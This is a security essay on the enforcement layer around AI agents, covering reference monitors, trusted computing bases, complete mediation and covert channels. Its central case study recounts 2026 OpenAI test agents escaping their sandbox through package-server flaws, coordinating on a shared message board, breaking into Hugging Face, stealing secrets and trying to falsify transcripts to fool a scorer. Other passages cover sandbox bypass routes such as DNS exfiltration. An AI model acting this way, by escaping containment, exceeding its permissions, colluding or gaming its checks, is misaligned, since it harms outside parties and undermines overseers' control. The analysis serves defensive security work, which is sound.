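# Can the software that constrains an AI system withstand that system?

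## What the enforcement layer is and what it must withstand

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as reading and writing files, running commands, fetching web pages and calling other services. The model produces only text. Some of that text is a request for an action in a fixed format, which an ordinary program reads and carries out. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. The enforcement layer is the part of that software, together with the operating system and hardware under it, that decides which requests go ahead, limits what they can reach, carries them out and records what happened. It exists to stop the model's bad requests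 from being carried out, and it works only if the model cannot get around it, mislead it or break it.

### One action, from proposal to record

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent for a chart, and the machine lacks the plotting library the agent chose. The agent proposes a command to download and install it. Developers run such commands every day, and this one is harmless, but installing a package means fetching code that strangers wrote and often running some of it immediately.

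*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an AI agent calls tools. The model returns a structured response. The agent's runtime, the program that hosts the loop, extracts the tool call and its arguments, executes the call, and appends the output to the list of messages that the model reads at its next step. An enforcement layer decides whether to allow the call after the runtime extracts it and before the runtime executes it.

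The *gate*, or action filter, makes this decision by allowing, refusing or changing the action. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) gives the cycle in symbols. Let t be the proposed tool call and s the current state of everything relevant to the policy. For the package, s might include the project's dependencies and the network addresses contacted so far. The gate holds the call, computes the state that would follow, s′ = Δ(s, t), and applies the policy to s′. If the policy returns "block", the gate discards s′, the state stays at s, and the agent receives structured feedback it can use to try something else. Otherwise the call runs and s′ becomes the new state.

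Gates in commercial use look messier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder pass without further checks. Most shell commands go to a classifier, a second language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve a command. The default rules allow the agent to install packages already declared in the project's manifest, the file listing its dependencies. For a new package, the classifier must decide whether a request for a chart also authorises the installation. Its instructions favour refusal, treating whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

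The *executor* then runs the allowed command with real permissions, usually the developer's own. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to running at ring 0, a processor's most privileged mode.

The *sandbox* is the restricted environment in which the installer, and any code it starts, should stay. According to Anthropic's documentation, a process in Claude Code's sandbox cannot modify files outside the working directory, can reach the internet only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and checks the destination, and passes these limits on to its child processes. The inherited limits matter for the package because the gate checked only one line of text, and the installer may start a dozen programs that nobody proposed. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor, notes that a check on tool calls covers only the actions an agent declares, while a check on input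 and output covers every channel. However, a monitor at the input and output level can only approximate where data came from, and nobody can specify the user's intent for it in advance. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise finds that where a mechanism is enforced determines both what it can observe and what it can block.

The last component is the *log*, which records the command, the decision and the outcome. Monitors (people or programs) search it for trouble that the gate missed. Pirch and colleagues report that most agents keep the log in a simple text file, which malicious tools can overwrite.

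### Where the burden goes

This arrangement is attractive because nobody has to trust the model. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as completely untrusted because they think it infeasible for the foreseeable future to make language models resist manipulation. They require the surrounding software to keep its guarantees even when an attacker controls the model's output. Several published designs check a model's proposals before execution in this way, and *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists some of them.

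Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* claims that with sandboxing, even a successful prompt injection (an attack by instructions planted in material the model reads) "is fully isolated". That may be true, but it is still a safety claim, now about file permissions, a proxy and an operating-system kernel rather than the model. It fails if any of those three components has a flaw that the model can reach and use.

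*Stop Means Stop* (2026) presents a gate and states openly that its guarantee holds provided that every effect passes through the gate. The designers do not prove this condition, but arrange for it by putting the gate at the one point where the agent framework calls its tools and by running a checker over the code, which they say only makes accidental bypass harder. *Agenra* (2026) describes a gate whose core functions have machine-checked proofs, but it still has to list what the design trusts without proof: the code that carries calls to the proved core, the declarations of where data came from, the verdicts of scanners, and the behaviour of outside tools.

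The exchange is still worth making because engineers can read software, test it and prove some things about it, and nobody can yet do as much for a large neural network. But it helps only if the software is good, and the early results are poor. Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four popular open-source agents in their recommended default settings, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three trials. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, the most widely used of the four, and seven succeeded against IronClaw, which its makers designed for security. None of the agents withstood every attack, even though the attackers in these tests had only modest capabilities. One reason that recurs across the four is that the code controlling file access runs at the same privilege level as the code processing input, so nothing protects the file controls when the input code goes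 wrong.

### Anderson's three requirements

The standard for such software is much older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set it out for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The defences of the time kept outsiders out but did little against a "malicious user", the study's term for someone with a legitimate account who writes and runs programs to seize control of the machine. Designers had assumed that violations would be accidental.

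James Anderson's panel proposed the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of authorised kinds of reference. One can picture the list as a matrix with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object, and the permitted operations in the cells. In the package example, the installer's row would contain "read, write" under the project folder, "connect" under the package registry and nothing under the developer's private keys.

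Any implementation must meet three requirements. It must be tamperproof, because a check gives no protection if the program being checked can alter it. It must always be invoked; if some programs bypass it, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it meets the other two requirements.

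Anderson applied the test to a Honeywell machine running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed within its own memory, but it suspended this check for most of the work the operating system did on a program's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system as a whole could not pass the test as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

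Today's agents do no better by these criteria. Li and colleagues took 116 protection and management mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for each in current agents. They found that 11 had carried over intact and 65 were missing. Rules written into a model's prompt, which many products still use as a safeguard, met none of Anderson's three requirements. Small size doesn't by itself make an agent secure either. Nanobot, another of the agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, has a core loop of under 6,000 lines, and seven of the attacks succeeded against it.

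### Counting what has to work

Anderson's monitor depends on authenticated users, physical security and working hardware, among other things. The *trusted computing base*, or TCB, is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, defined it as all of an operating system's access control mechanisms. ATIS's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, an entry in a telecommunications glossary, extends the term to hardware and firmware. According to the entry, enforcement depends on correct mechanisms, protection of those mechanisms, and correct settings for the policy. A component is trusted in this sense if its failure would break the claim, whether or not it deserves the trust.

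For the package installation, one claim is that the installer can change only the project folder, can contact only permitted addresses and leaves a true record. The TCB for that claim includes at least the following.

| Component | What the claim needs from it | Input the model can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel and hardware | Keep the installer apart from the rest of the machine | Every system call the installer makes |
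| Container runtime or sandboxing tool | Set the limits before the installer starts | The command it launches |
| Network relay and proxy | Pass traffic only to permitted addresses | Every connection request |
| Gate, with any classifier | Decide according to the policy | The proposed command |
| Executor | Run what the gate allowed and nothing else | The allowed command |
| Policy files | State the intended limits | None, if the model cannot write to them |
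| Credentials | Stay out of the installer's reach | None, if they sit outside the sandbox |
| Update channel | Deliver genuine versions of all the rest | None, if the model cannot publish to it |
| Log and monitors | Keep and read a true record | Commands and program output |

The number of parts that must be relied on depends on the claim. If the claim is only that the installer cannot read the developer's private keys, the log is not one of them. The number also depends on the installation. On Linux, Anthropic's documentation lists bubblewrap (which enforces the file limits), socat (which relays network traffic) and an optional filter that blocks one further kind of connection between local programs. Because the filter is optional, two users of the same product may rely on different parts.

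The right-hand column shows the *attack surface*, the part of the enforcement layer that processes input the model can influence. A component can be essential but hard to attack, like a policy file the model can't write to. The kernel and the classifier that is itself a language model are the most problematic entries. The kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code and takes requests directly from code the model chose to run. The classifier reads text the agent wrote, and nobody can analyse it as completely as Anderson asked. The "if" clauses also matter because when a gate consults a project's manifest, the manifest becomes part of the policy, and anyone who can edit it can influence the decision.

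### An adversary that starts inside

The model is more like Anderson's malicious user than an outsider trying to break in. It has legitimate access from the start, so a perimeter defence cannot keep it out. It also runs code by design. In Anderson's study, the ability to run arbitrary programs is what a malicious user generally needs to take over a system, and a coding agent would be useless without it. Pirch and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the source code and default configuration. This assumption is customary in operating-system security and seems right for a model that may have read the code in training.

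The model also sees how the layer responds. In Claude Code, a refusal includes its reason so that the agent can find a safer way to do the job. This is sensible because the agent can recover from a mistaken refusal with a single retry, but it also shows an adversary what the layer blocks. Anthropic limits retries by stopping the model after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The system then calls a person, or ends the process if no one is there.

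Such limits still leave the model several tries. The full classifier let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Anthropic collected from real sessions. If each try independently had that chance of passing, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 43% in three tries (1 − 0.83³) and about 98% in 20. These figures are only illustrative, because real tries would not be independent, the sample is small, and the agents in it were not looking for weak spots. Still, an average miss rate is a poor measure of protection against a system that can try again, since the chance of a miss grows with the number of tries. The limits also count only the classifier's refusals, not the error messages that the model sees when the sandbox stops a write.

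Anderson therefore demanded that, before a system goes into such use, someone conclusively demonstrate that a malicious user cannot gain control of it.

### Three kinds of adversarial model

Three kinds of model can put this pressure on the layer. The first has harmful aims, because training went wrong or somebody planted a backdoor. At the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote in its auto mode post that it did not see models pursuing their own goals in practice, though it tests every release for this.

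Another pursues the task it was given, but by forbidden means. In one ordinary example from Anthropic's incident log, an agent met an authentication error and searched configuration files for other access tokens. In a second, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried with the check switched off. The escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment in July 2026 looks like a far more serious case of the same kind.

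The last is a model steered by hostile input. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) defines indirect prompt injection as planting malicious instructions in external data that the model processes, such as a web page. The model may act for the attacker even if it has no bad disposition. NIST classifies the risks slightly differently, separating hostile data from planted backdoors and grouping specification gaming and misaligned objectives together as risks from uncompromised models.

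The layer needs the same defences in all these cases because it responds to actions regardless of motive. Anthropic likewise says the defence at its own gate is to block the action, whatever the cause. InfoQ (2026) reports an exercise in which Claude exfiltrated data in 24 of 25 attempts. It concludes that limits on files and outgoing traffic must stop credential theft even when the request looks authorised, whether it came from a user, a model's mistake or malicious tool output.

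Evidence about one kind of model may not carry over to another. Anthropic tuned its classifier on overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had examples of those. An overeager agent tries to make its deployment succeed and takes the obvious shortcut. A model with harmful aims could behave well under test, look for a rare input that the gate handles incorrectly, and wait to use it. The layer has to withstand this third kind of model, and it should then need little extra work to handle the other two.

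### When the layer works and the policy is wrong

Suppose the package is malicious, the manifest lists it, and the policy permits whatever the manifest lists. The gate allows the command, the executor runs exactly that command, the installer stays in its sandbox, and the log is accurate. The package may still do harm inside the project folder, but the enforcement layer has not failed, because it correctly enforced a bad policy. If the installer altered a file elsewhere on the machine, against the policy, that would be a security failure of the layer.

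Irvine writes in *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education* that the concept is neutral between policies and provides no test of whether a policy is appropriate. Whether a policy makes sense and whether a system enforces it correctly require separate evidence. *Agenra*'s monitor has the same limit. It checks that a human approval exists and has not already been used, but not whether the reviewer judged well. Similarly, a list of permitted internet domains restricts where data may go, but not what a permitted site does with it.

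The line is less clear when the policy is a paragraph of English that a language model interprets. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. A request to "clean up" a code submission, for instance, does not mention overwriting its history. This counts as an enforcement failure, because the policy forbade unauthorised actions and the gate let one through. But nobody could have proved the gate correct beforehand, because "authorised" had no exact definition.

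### The properties to be shown

For an enforcement layer to withstand the model it constrains, its builders have to show that it has these properties:

1. **Complete mediation:** every action with an outside effect passes through the gate.
2. **No borrowed authority:** no trusted program uses its own permissions to do for the model what the policy denies the model.
3. **Agreement:** the executor carries out the same action that the gate judged, with the same meaning and the same target.
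4. **Isolation:** code that the model runs in the sandbox cannot affect or read anything outside it except through permitted channels, even when the model wrote that code to find a flaw.
5. **Protected policies, monitors and logs:** the model cannot alter the rules, silence the monitors or falsify the record.
6. **Verifiability:** the trusted computing base is explicit, and small enough for people to check the evidence for the other five properties completely.

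## How OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment, reached the internet and took control of some of the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this; they were trying to pass the test. Their enforcement layer failed at many points over about ten weeks, and most of the dates are now public.

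OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 that describes the security failures in order. On the same day, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research published an outside study of the agents' behaviour, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They read the agents' messages and reasoning, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards from the study. Nearly everything known about which protections failed, and why, therefore comes from OpenAI, which built them.

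### The intended design

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, a sandbox with tools such as a command shell and Python. Rules set outside the container governed what the agent could reach on the network, and the agents in the hacking tests had no direct internet access. OpenAI had left its usual reviewing systems off, so no system checked each command. The sandbox and the network boundary were almost the only constraints on the agents.

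OpenAI ran its own package server, JFrog's Artifactory, inside the research environment so that agents could still install packages. When an agent requested a package, Artifactory fetched it from outside and kept a copy. Some workloads could also read web pages through a second service, WebCache, under central controls.

This design is reasonable and common, but it gave Artifactory the outside connection that the containers lacked, and Artifactory took requests from every agent. Many workloads also shared one credential for it. Keeping agents off the internet depended on Artifactory doing nothing except fetching packages, so Artifactory was part of the trusted computing base, and it had a large attack surface.

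OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which gives an agent a program with a particular vulnerability. The agent must write a working exploit and prove that it works by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the program protects. OpenAI's products use classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests, but the company switched these off for the test so that it could measure what the models could do.

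### May: a message board and a way out

The trouble began in training, on office work. On May 8 an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After a long search for a solution the agent attempted a *server-side request forgery* against Artifactory, an attack in which a server makes a network request for someone who could not make it directly. The attempt failed, but it left a file on the server. (OpenAI's table of events puts the first such file earlier still, on April 20.)

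Four days later another agent, missing a protein database file, left a note on Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it. By May 13 other agents had found notes like this and were adding their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The agents did not have to break anything to create it, because the shared credential let them write to the server. Isolation between agents failed, since they were supposed to work separately. So did *least privilege*, the principle that each user or program gets only the permissions its job requires, because installing a package does not require the ability to leave messages.

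On May 26 the request forgery worked, partly because of information from the message board, and gave agents internet access. Mediation failed because traffic could now leave through a server that the boundary trusted, even though the boundary still stopped traffic from the containers. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload, which did have permission to use WebCache, found six Hugging Face access tokens that people had exposed online. They used the tokens to create a repository and set up a relay on Hugging Face's platform, so a service meant for reading the web had passed on requests that changed things on another company's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode is connected to the July attack.

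Around then, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team at OpenAI noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is mainly about those signals.

### June 26 to July 7: an alert, a compromise and a restart

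On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym found a previously unknown authentication flaw in Artifactory that let them escalate an ordinary credential to administrator privileges. Many workloads could have exploited the flaw because they shared that credential. The agents created a persistent account and installed extensions that ran their commands on the server.

The next day, a monitoring tool detected port scanning inside the research environment and raised an alert. The responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff then wrongly advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons. Hacking may have looked like normal behaviour in a hacking test, which would make such tests hard to monitor.

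The agents carried on for another week, until the volume of their activity brought Artifactory down late on July 4. While restoring it, responders found the unauthorised account and the extensions, and recognised an administrator-level compromise, which was by then nine days old. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a fresh copy. They also removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the paths that led to the authentication flaw.

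These were sensible repairs to the flaw OpenAI had found. But the leaders in charge of detection and response did not yet understand the message board or its significance, although the June 27 responders had described it. The repairs also left in place a setup in which any sufficiently serious flaw in Artifactory would give the agents access to the internet. OpenAI resumed the hacking evaluations on July 7.

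### July 8 to 13: out again, and into Hugging Face

Agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than two days after the new server came online, by using another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. Later that day they had a message board again, this time writing messages into folder names. According to Wijk and colleagues, this took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, so withdrawing the shared credential had not stopped the agents from exchanging messages.

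The events of July 9 show how the layers depended on one another. Two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine that surrounded their containers, which was a failure of isolation. The second agent then tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, and it went through Artifactory instead.

On the same day, agents exploited another previously unknown flaw, which made Artifactory interpret one request in two ways. As a result, Artifactory stored the agents' own software under the name of a trusted test program. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the agents' version.

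Outside the test environment, the agents also took over a test application that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had left open without a password, and used leaked credentials for an account at a storage service that OpenAI does not name. On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board.

The intrusion began early on July 11, when an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to disclose its own credentials while processing the file. By the afternoon, another weakness in the handling of datasets let agents run commands there. They then ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, gained full control of at least one underlying machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server process to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face shut them out on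 July 13. That day, agents also used another previously unknown flaw to run code inside Artifactory and stole the key it uses to sign administrators' access tokens.

### July 16 to 20: detection and containment

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

Some of the worst damage to OpenAI's own systems came after its monitoring raised an alert, at 12:03 UTC on July 19, about unusual account activity connected to Artifactory. Responders did not link the alert to Hugging Face at first, and they began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys. They also used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to break out of a container and take full control of the machine beneath it. Agents running a different internal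 model meanwhile found the stolen signing key, which the earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory's cache, and made themselves administrators again.

On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and reported them. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to an August talk by OpenAI that Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, blocked ExploitGym from running and, at first, denied the research containers all outbound network access. Agents had first reached the internet through Artifactory 55 days earlier.

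### Sorting the causes

It would be easy to blame all this on zero-days, the flaws that nobody could have patched in advance. The record is more mixed.

| Kind of cause | Instances | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | Artifactory, on June 26, July 8, July 9 and July 13 | Administrator rights, internet access, substituted software, code execution |
| Known flaw without a patch in place | Linux kernel, July 19 | Escape from a container to the machine beneath |
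| Shared, leaked or abandoned credentials | The common Artifactory credential; tokens exposed online; the signing key in the cache | Writing to the server, entry to other companies' services, renewed administrator rights |
| Ordinary functions | Files and folder names on Artifactory | Communication between agents |
| Human decisions | Continuing the run after June 27; restarting on July 7 | Time |

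OpenAI does not say whether the flaw agents used on May 26 was already known, so the table leaves it out. Faster patching would have helped only against the kernel flaw, and by then the attack on Hugging Face was over.

It is harder to judge whether stopping on June 27 would have prevented the intrusion. It would have ended a run whose agents already had administrator rights, and it might have led somebody to look properly at the message board. But OpenAI did halt the evaluations and rebuild the server a week later, and agents got out again almost at once. Stopping would probably have been enough only if OpenAI had also changed the design before restarting. The zero-days were severe because Artifactory could open connections to arbitrary addresses. Without that ability, the same flaws would still have given the agents control of a package server, but not a way to attack another company.

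### What the agents were after

OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was roughly 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one (0.93/198 against 0.07/700). Many of the unsolved tasks are probably impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability.

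Participation in the board also rose with reasoning effort, meaning the amount of text a model may produce while working on a problem. The two findings overlap, since an agent that can't solve its task keeps working and has more time to try other things. They still suggest checking that tasks can be solved and limiting the budget, because a persistent agent with a broken task has a reason to attack its surroundings, and a large budget gives it more time to do so.

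The figures in this paragraph come from Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which is sold to the public. When the attack started, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined in.

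Only a small fraction of the agents misbehaved this way, but those that did could share their discoveries. One agent found the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds used them within hours. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the others. Testing one agent in one sandbox would not have revealed this cooperation.

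The accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, and Fortune (2026) reported the same in July. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. The researchers had no time to check the classification closely, and they say the two motives are often hard to separate.

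By then the agents had little use for solutions, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could compute the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Much of their joint effort went into getting past this check, including work on falsifying the transcripts. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI never ran such a check, so the agents could have submitted the computed flags and received full marks. A defender who correctly judged that the agents had nothing to gain from breaking into Hugging Face would have wrongly predicted that they would not do it.

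Many of the agents recognised that the attack was off limits. One wrote in its reasoning, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." At least one agent refused to take part. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. The agents had a similar motive to the overeager agents in Anthropic's incident log, but they spent days hunting for unknown flaws. Designers of an enforcement layer therefore cannot assume that a model that means no harm will mount only a weak attack.

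Training seems to have contributed. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more frequent during part of one run. In one case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its interface offered no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser had full administrative rights, used them to change the time, and received a reward for completing the task. The same model was in training while the first message board and the first route to the internet were open. A gap in a training environment does more harm than a gap elsewhere because training can reward the model for finding it.

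These behavioural findings also have limits. OpenAI chose which dates the outside researchers could study and had the right to redact anything not already public. The three researchers had six days on site and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to do most of the reading. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them. The counts of messages and agents are fairly reliable because they come from a copy of the board and from messages traced to their senders, but the findings about motives and rare behaviour are less reliable.

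### Would the production safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI stresses that the agents ran without the protections its customers get. It makes four retrospective claims about what those protections would have done, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

The first is that OpenAI's cyber classifiers would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. That is no doubt true, because the test consists of writing exploits. But the classifiers would have flagged the permitted work along with the escape, which is why OpenAI had turned them off.

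Next, OpenAI built a new evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products. These made the model much less inclined to compromise outside infrastructure, but they did not prevent it from doing so. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents in the attack, about seven would have remained. Seven agents would have shared far fewer discoveries, and the attack might have failed, though a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

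The claim about "auto-review" is more relevant to an enforcement layer, because it concerns a gate where a second model checks actions that need extra permissions before they go ahead. OpenAI ran auto-review over some of the incident's transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. However, OpenAI does not report a false alarm rate, and these agents had not been trying to get past that reviewer. They might well have tried if it had been present, since they put so much work into fooling a scorer that did not exist.

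OpenAI says that the monitoring it now applies to models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but the run continued even after a tool raised an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI immediately removed Artifactory from the research containers' environment and required every workload there to run inside a small virtual machine, which isolates the agent's code from the host better than a container does. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

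The longer plan assumes that an agent may take over any single workload, service or machine, including through a flaw nobody knows about. High-risk workloads are no longer allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly through another service. Two separate sets of network controls now restrict them, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster of machines, and OpenAI is adding technical measures to keep a compromised workload from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still contact, which most directly addresses what happened with Artifactory. Because a later change to the system can undo a protection that used to work, OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to attack these defences regularly.

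For detection, OpenAI is adding sensors on the host machines and decoys that reveal an intruder, and it is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation runs. It is also training its models in ways that discourage unauthorised access and the exploitation of faulty tasks.

The new rule for responders may matter as much as any of the software. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default of June 27, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Software that ends an evaluation when nobody answers the page is still in development.

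High-risk workloads that need web content for a specific purpose may get it from a cached internet service. OpenAI also lets other research workloads use this service to fetch live pages in approved cases. Like Artifactory, the service takes requests from agents and has a connection they lack. Independent firewalls now stand behind it, but the agents' isolation still depends partly on how the service handles their requests.

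## Routes around the gate and borrowed authority

OpenAI's network rules worked at the containers, but its agents still got out through the package server. Complete mediation, which means checking every access, is a property of the whole system, so it can't be established by checking the rules one at a time.

### Complete mediation as a claim about a graph

Complete mediation can be defined exactly using a graph. The graph has a point for everything that can act or hold data, including the code the model runs, each service, each shared file and each outside system. An arrow runs from A to B wherever A can influence what B does, whether by sending it a request, writing a file that B reads or changing its settings. Complete mediation holds if every path from the model to an outside effect passes through the gate.

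One can test whether every route from the model to an outside effect passes through the gate by deleting the gate and its arrows from the graph, then listing every point the model can still reach. The claim holds if none of those points is an outside effect. A computer can run this search in time proportional to the number of points and arrows, so it is fast even for a large network. Drawing the graph correctly is much harder, because one missing arrow can make a false claim pass the test.

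An example graph has four points: a container that runs the model's code, a filter that checks outgoing connections, a package server and the internet. The container can reach the internet through the filter, and it can also reach the package server, which has its own internet connection. The administrators have blocked direct connections from the container to the internet, and a test from inside the container confirms that they fail. But if we delete the filter from the graph, the path through the package server remains, so the claim that every path from the container to the internet passes through the filter is false.

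| Response | Path left after deleting the gate | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the server's outside connection | None | Someone has to load packages by another route |
| Send the server's connections through the filter too | None | The filter sees requests in the server's name and must work out who wanted them |
| Trust the server to fetch only packages | None, as long as the server counts as a gate | The server must meet Anderson's three requirements |

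Trusting the server is the easiest choice and the most fragile. A careful designer would search for routes around the gate twice, first assuming that the server behaves as intended and then assuming that the model controls it. In OpenAI's environment, the second search finds a route.

The helper can be a service that few people would think of as a way out, such as DNS, which looks up the numerical address behind a name. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in small virtual machines, let web traffic go only to approved addresses, but it forwarded every DNS lookup to the host machine without checking it against the approved list. According to OSV's *Docker Sandboxes network egress allowlist bypass via unfiltered DNS resolution* (2026), a database entry that carries Docker's own description, a program in the sandbox could therefore smuggle data out in the names it looked up.

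Code can also have two paths to the same object. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, describes a case in the same product. An operator could attach a host directory as read-only, but the software applied that restriction to only one of the two paths from the sandbox to the directory. Code in the sandbox could still write to the directory through the other path.

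### The confinement problem

The lookup flaw is a small instance of an old problem. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Designers already knew fairly well how to stop such a program from reading or changing files it had no right to. Lampson wanted to stop it from passing the customer's data to the program's owner, and found that access control was not enough.

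He sorted the possible leaks into three categories. Storage channels are places where the program can write and somebody else can later read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services, whose amount could encode a few bits of the data. *Covert channels* are things that nobody meant to carry information. For example, a program can send a message by alternating between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can read the message from its own slowdown.

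Access control covers a list of operations that the system's designers defined, so someone can check them all. Confinement also has to account for anything an outsider can observe that varies with the program's behaviour. Any such effect can be a covert channel, which is an arrow on the graph that nobody intended to put there. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every covert channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

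A weak channel can still be enough to leak a secret key. Suppose a listener guesses each transmitted bit correctly only 51% of the time. The channel's capacity is 1 − H(0.51), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), or about 0.00029 bits per signal. With near-ideal encoding, a 256-bit key needs roughly 890,000 signals, which takes about 15 minutes at 1,000 signals a second.

Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. He thought this impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He replaced it with a rule of *transitivity*, under which a confined program may call an untrusted program only if that program is also confined. OpenAI's package server was neither confined nor trustworthy, although this rule required it to be one or the other.

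To close covert channels, the operating system can force the program's visible behaviour to follow a pattern the customer sets, if necessary by slowing it down or adding pointless disk activity, but this is inefficient. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert ones seemed to impose an unreasonable performance penalty. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and bound its rate.

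A bound on capacity protects large secrets better than small ones. At one bit per second, a terabyte of model weights would take about 250,000 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes. Capacity limits can therefore protect the weights, but keys should be kept out of the sandbox.

A covert channel carries only information, so it cannot change a file at another company unless a recipient, which could be another copy of the model, acts on the message. It is therefore easier for builders to justify the claim that a model cannot act on outside systems than the claim that no data can leave.

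### The confused deputy

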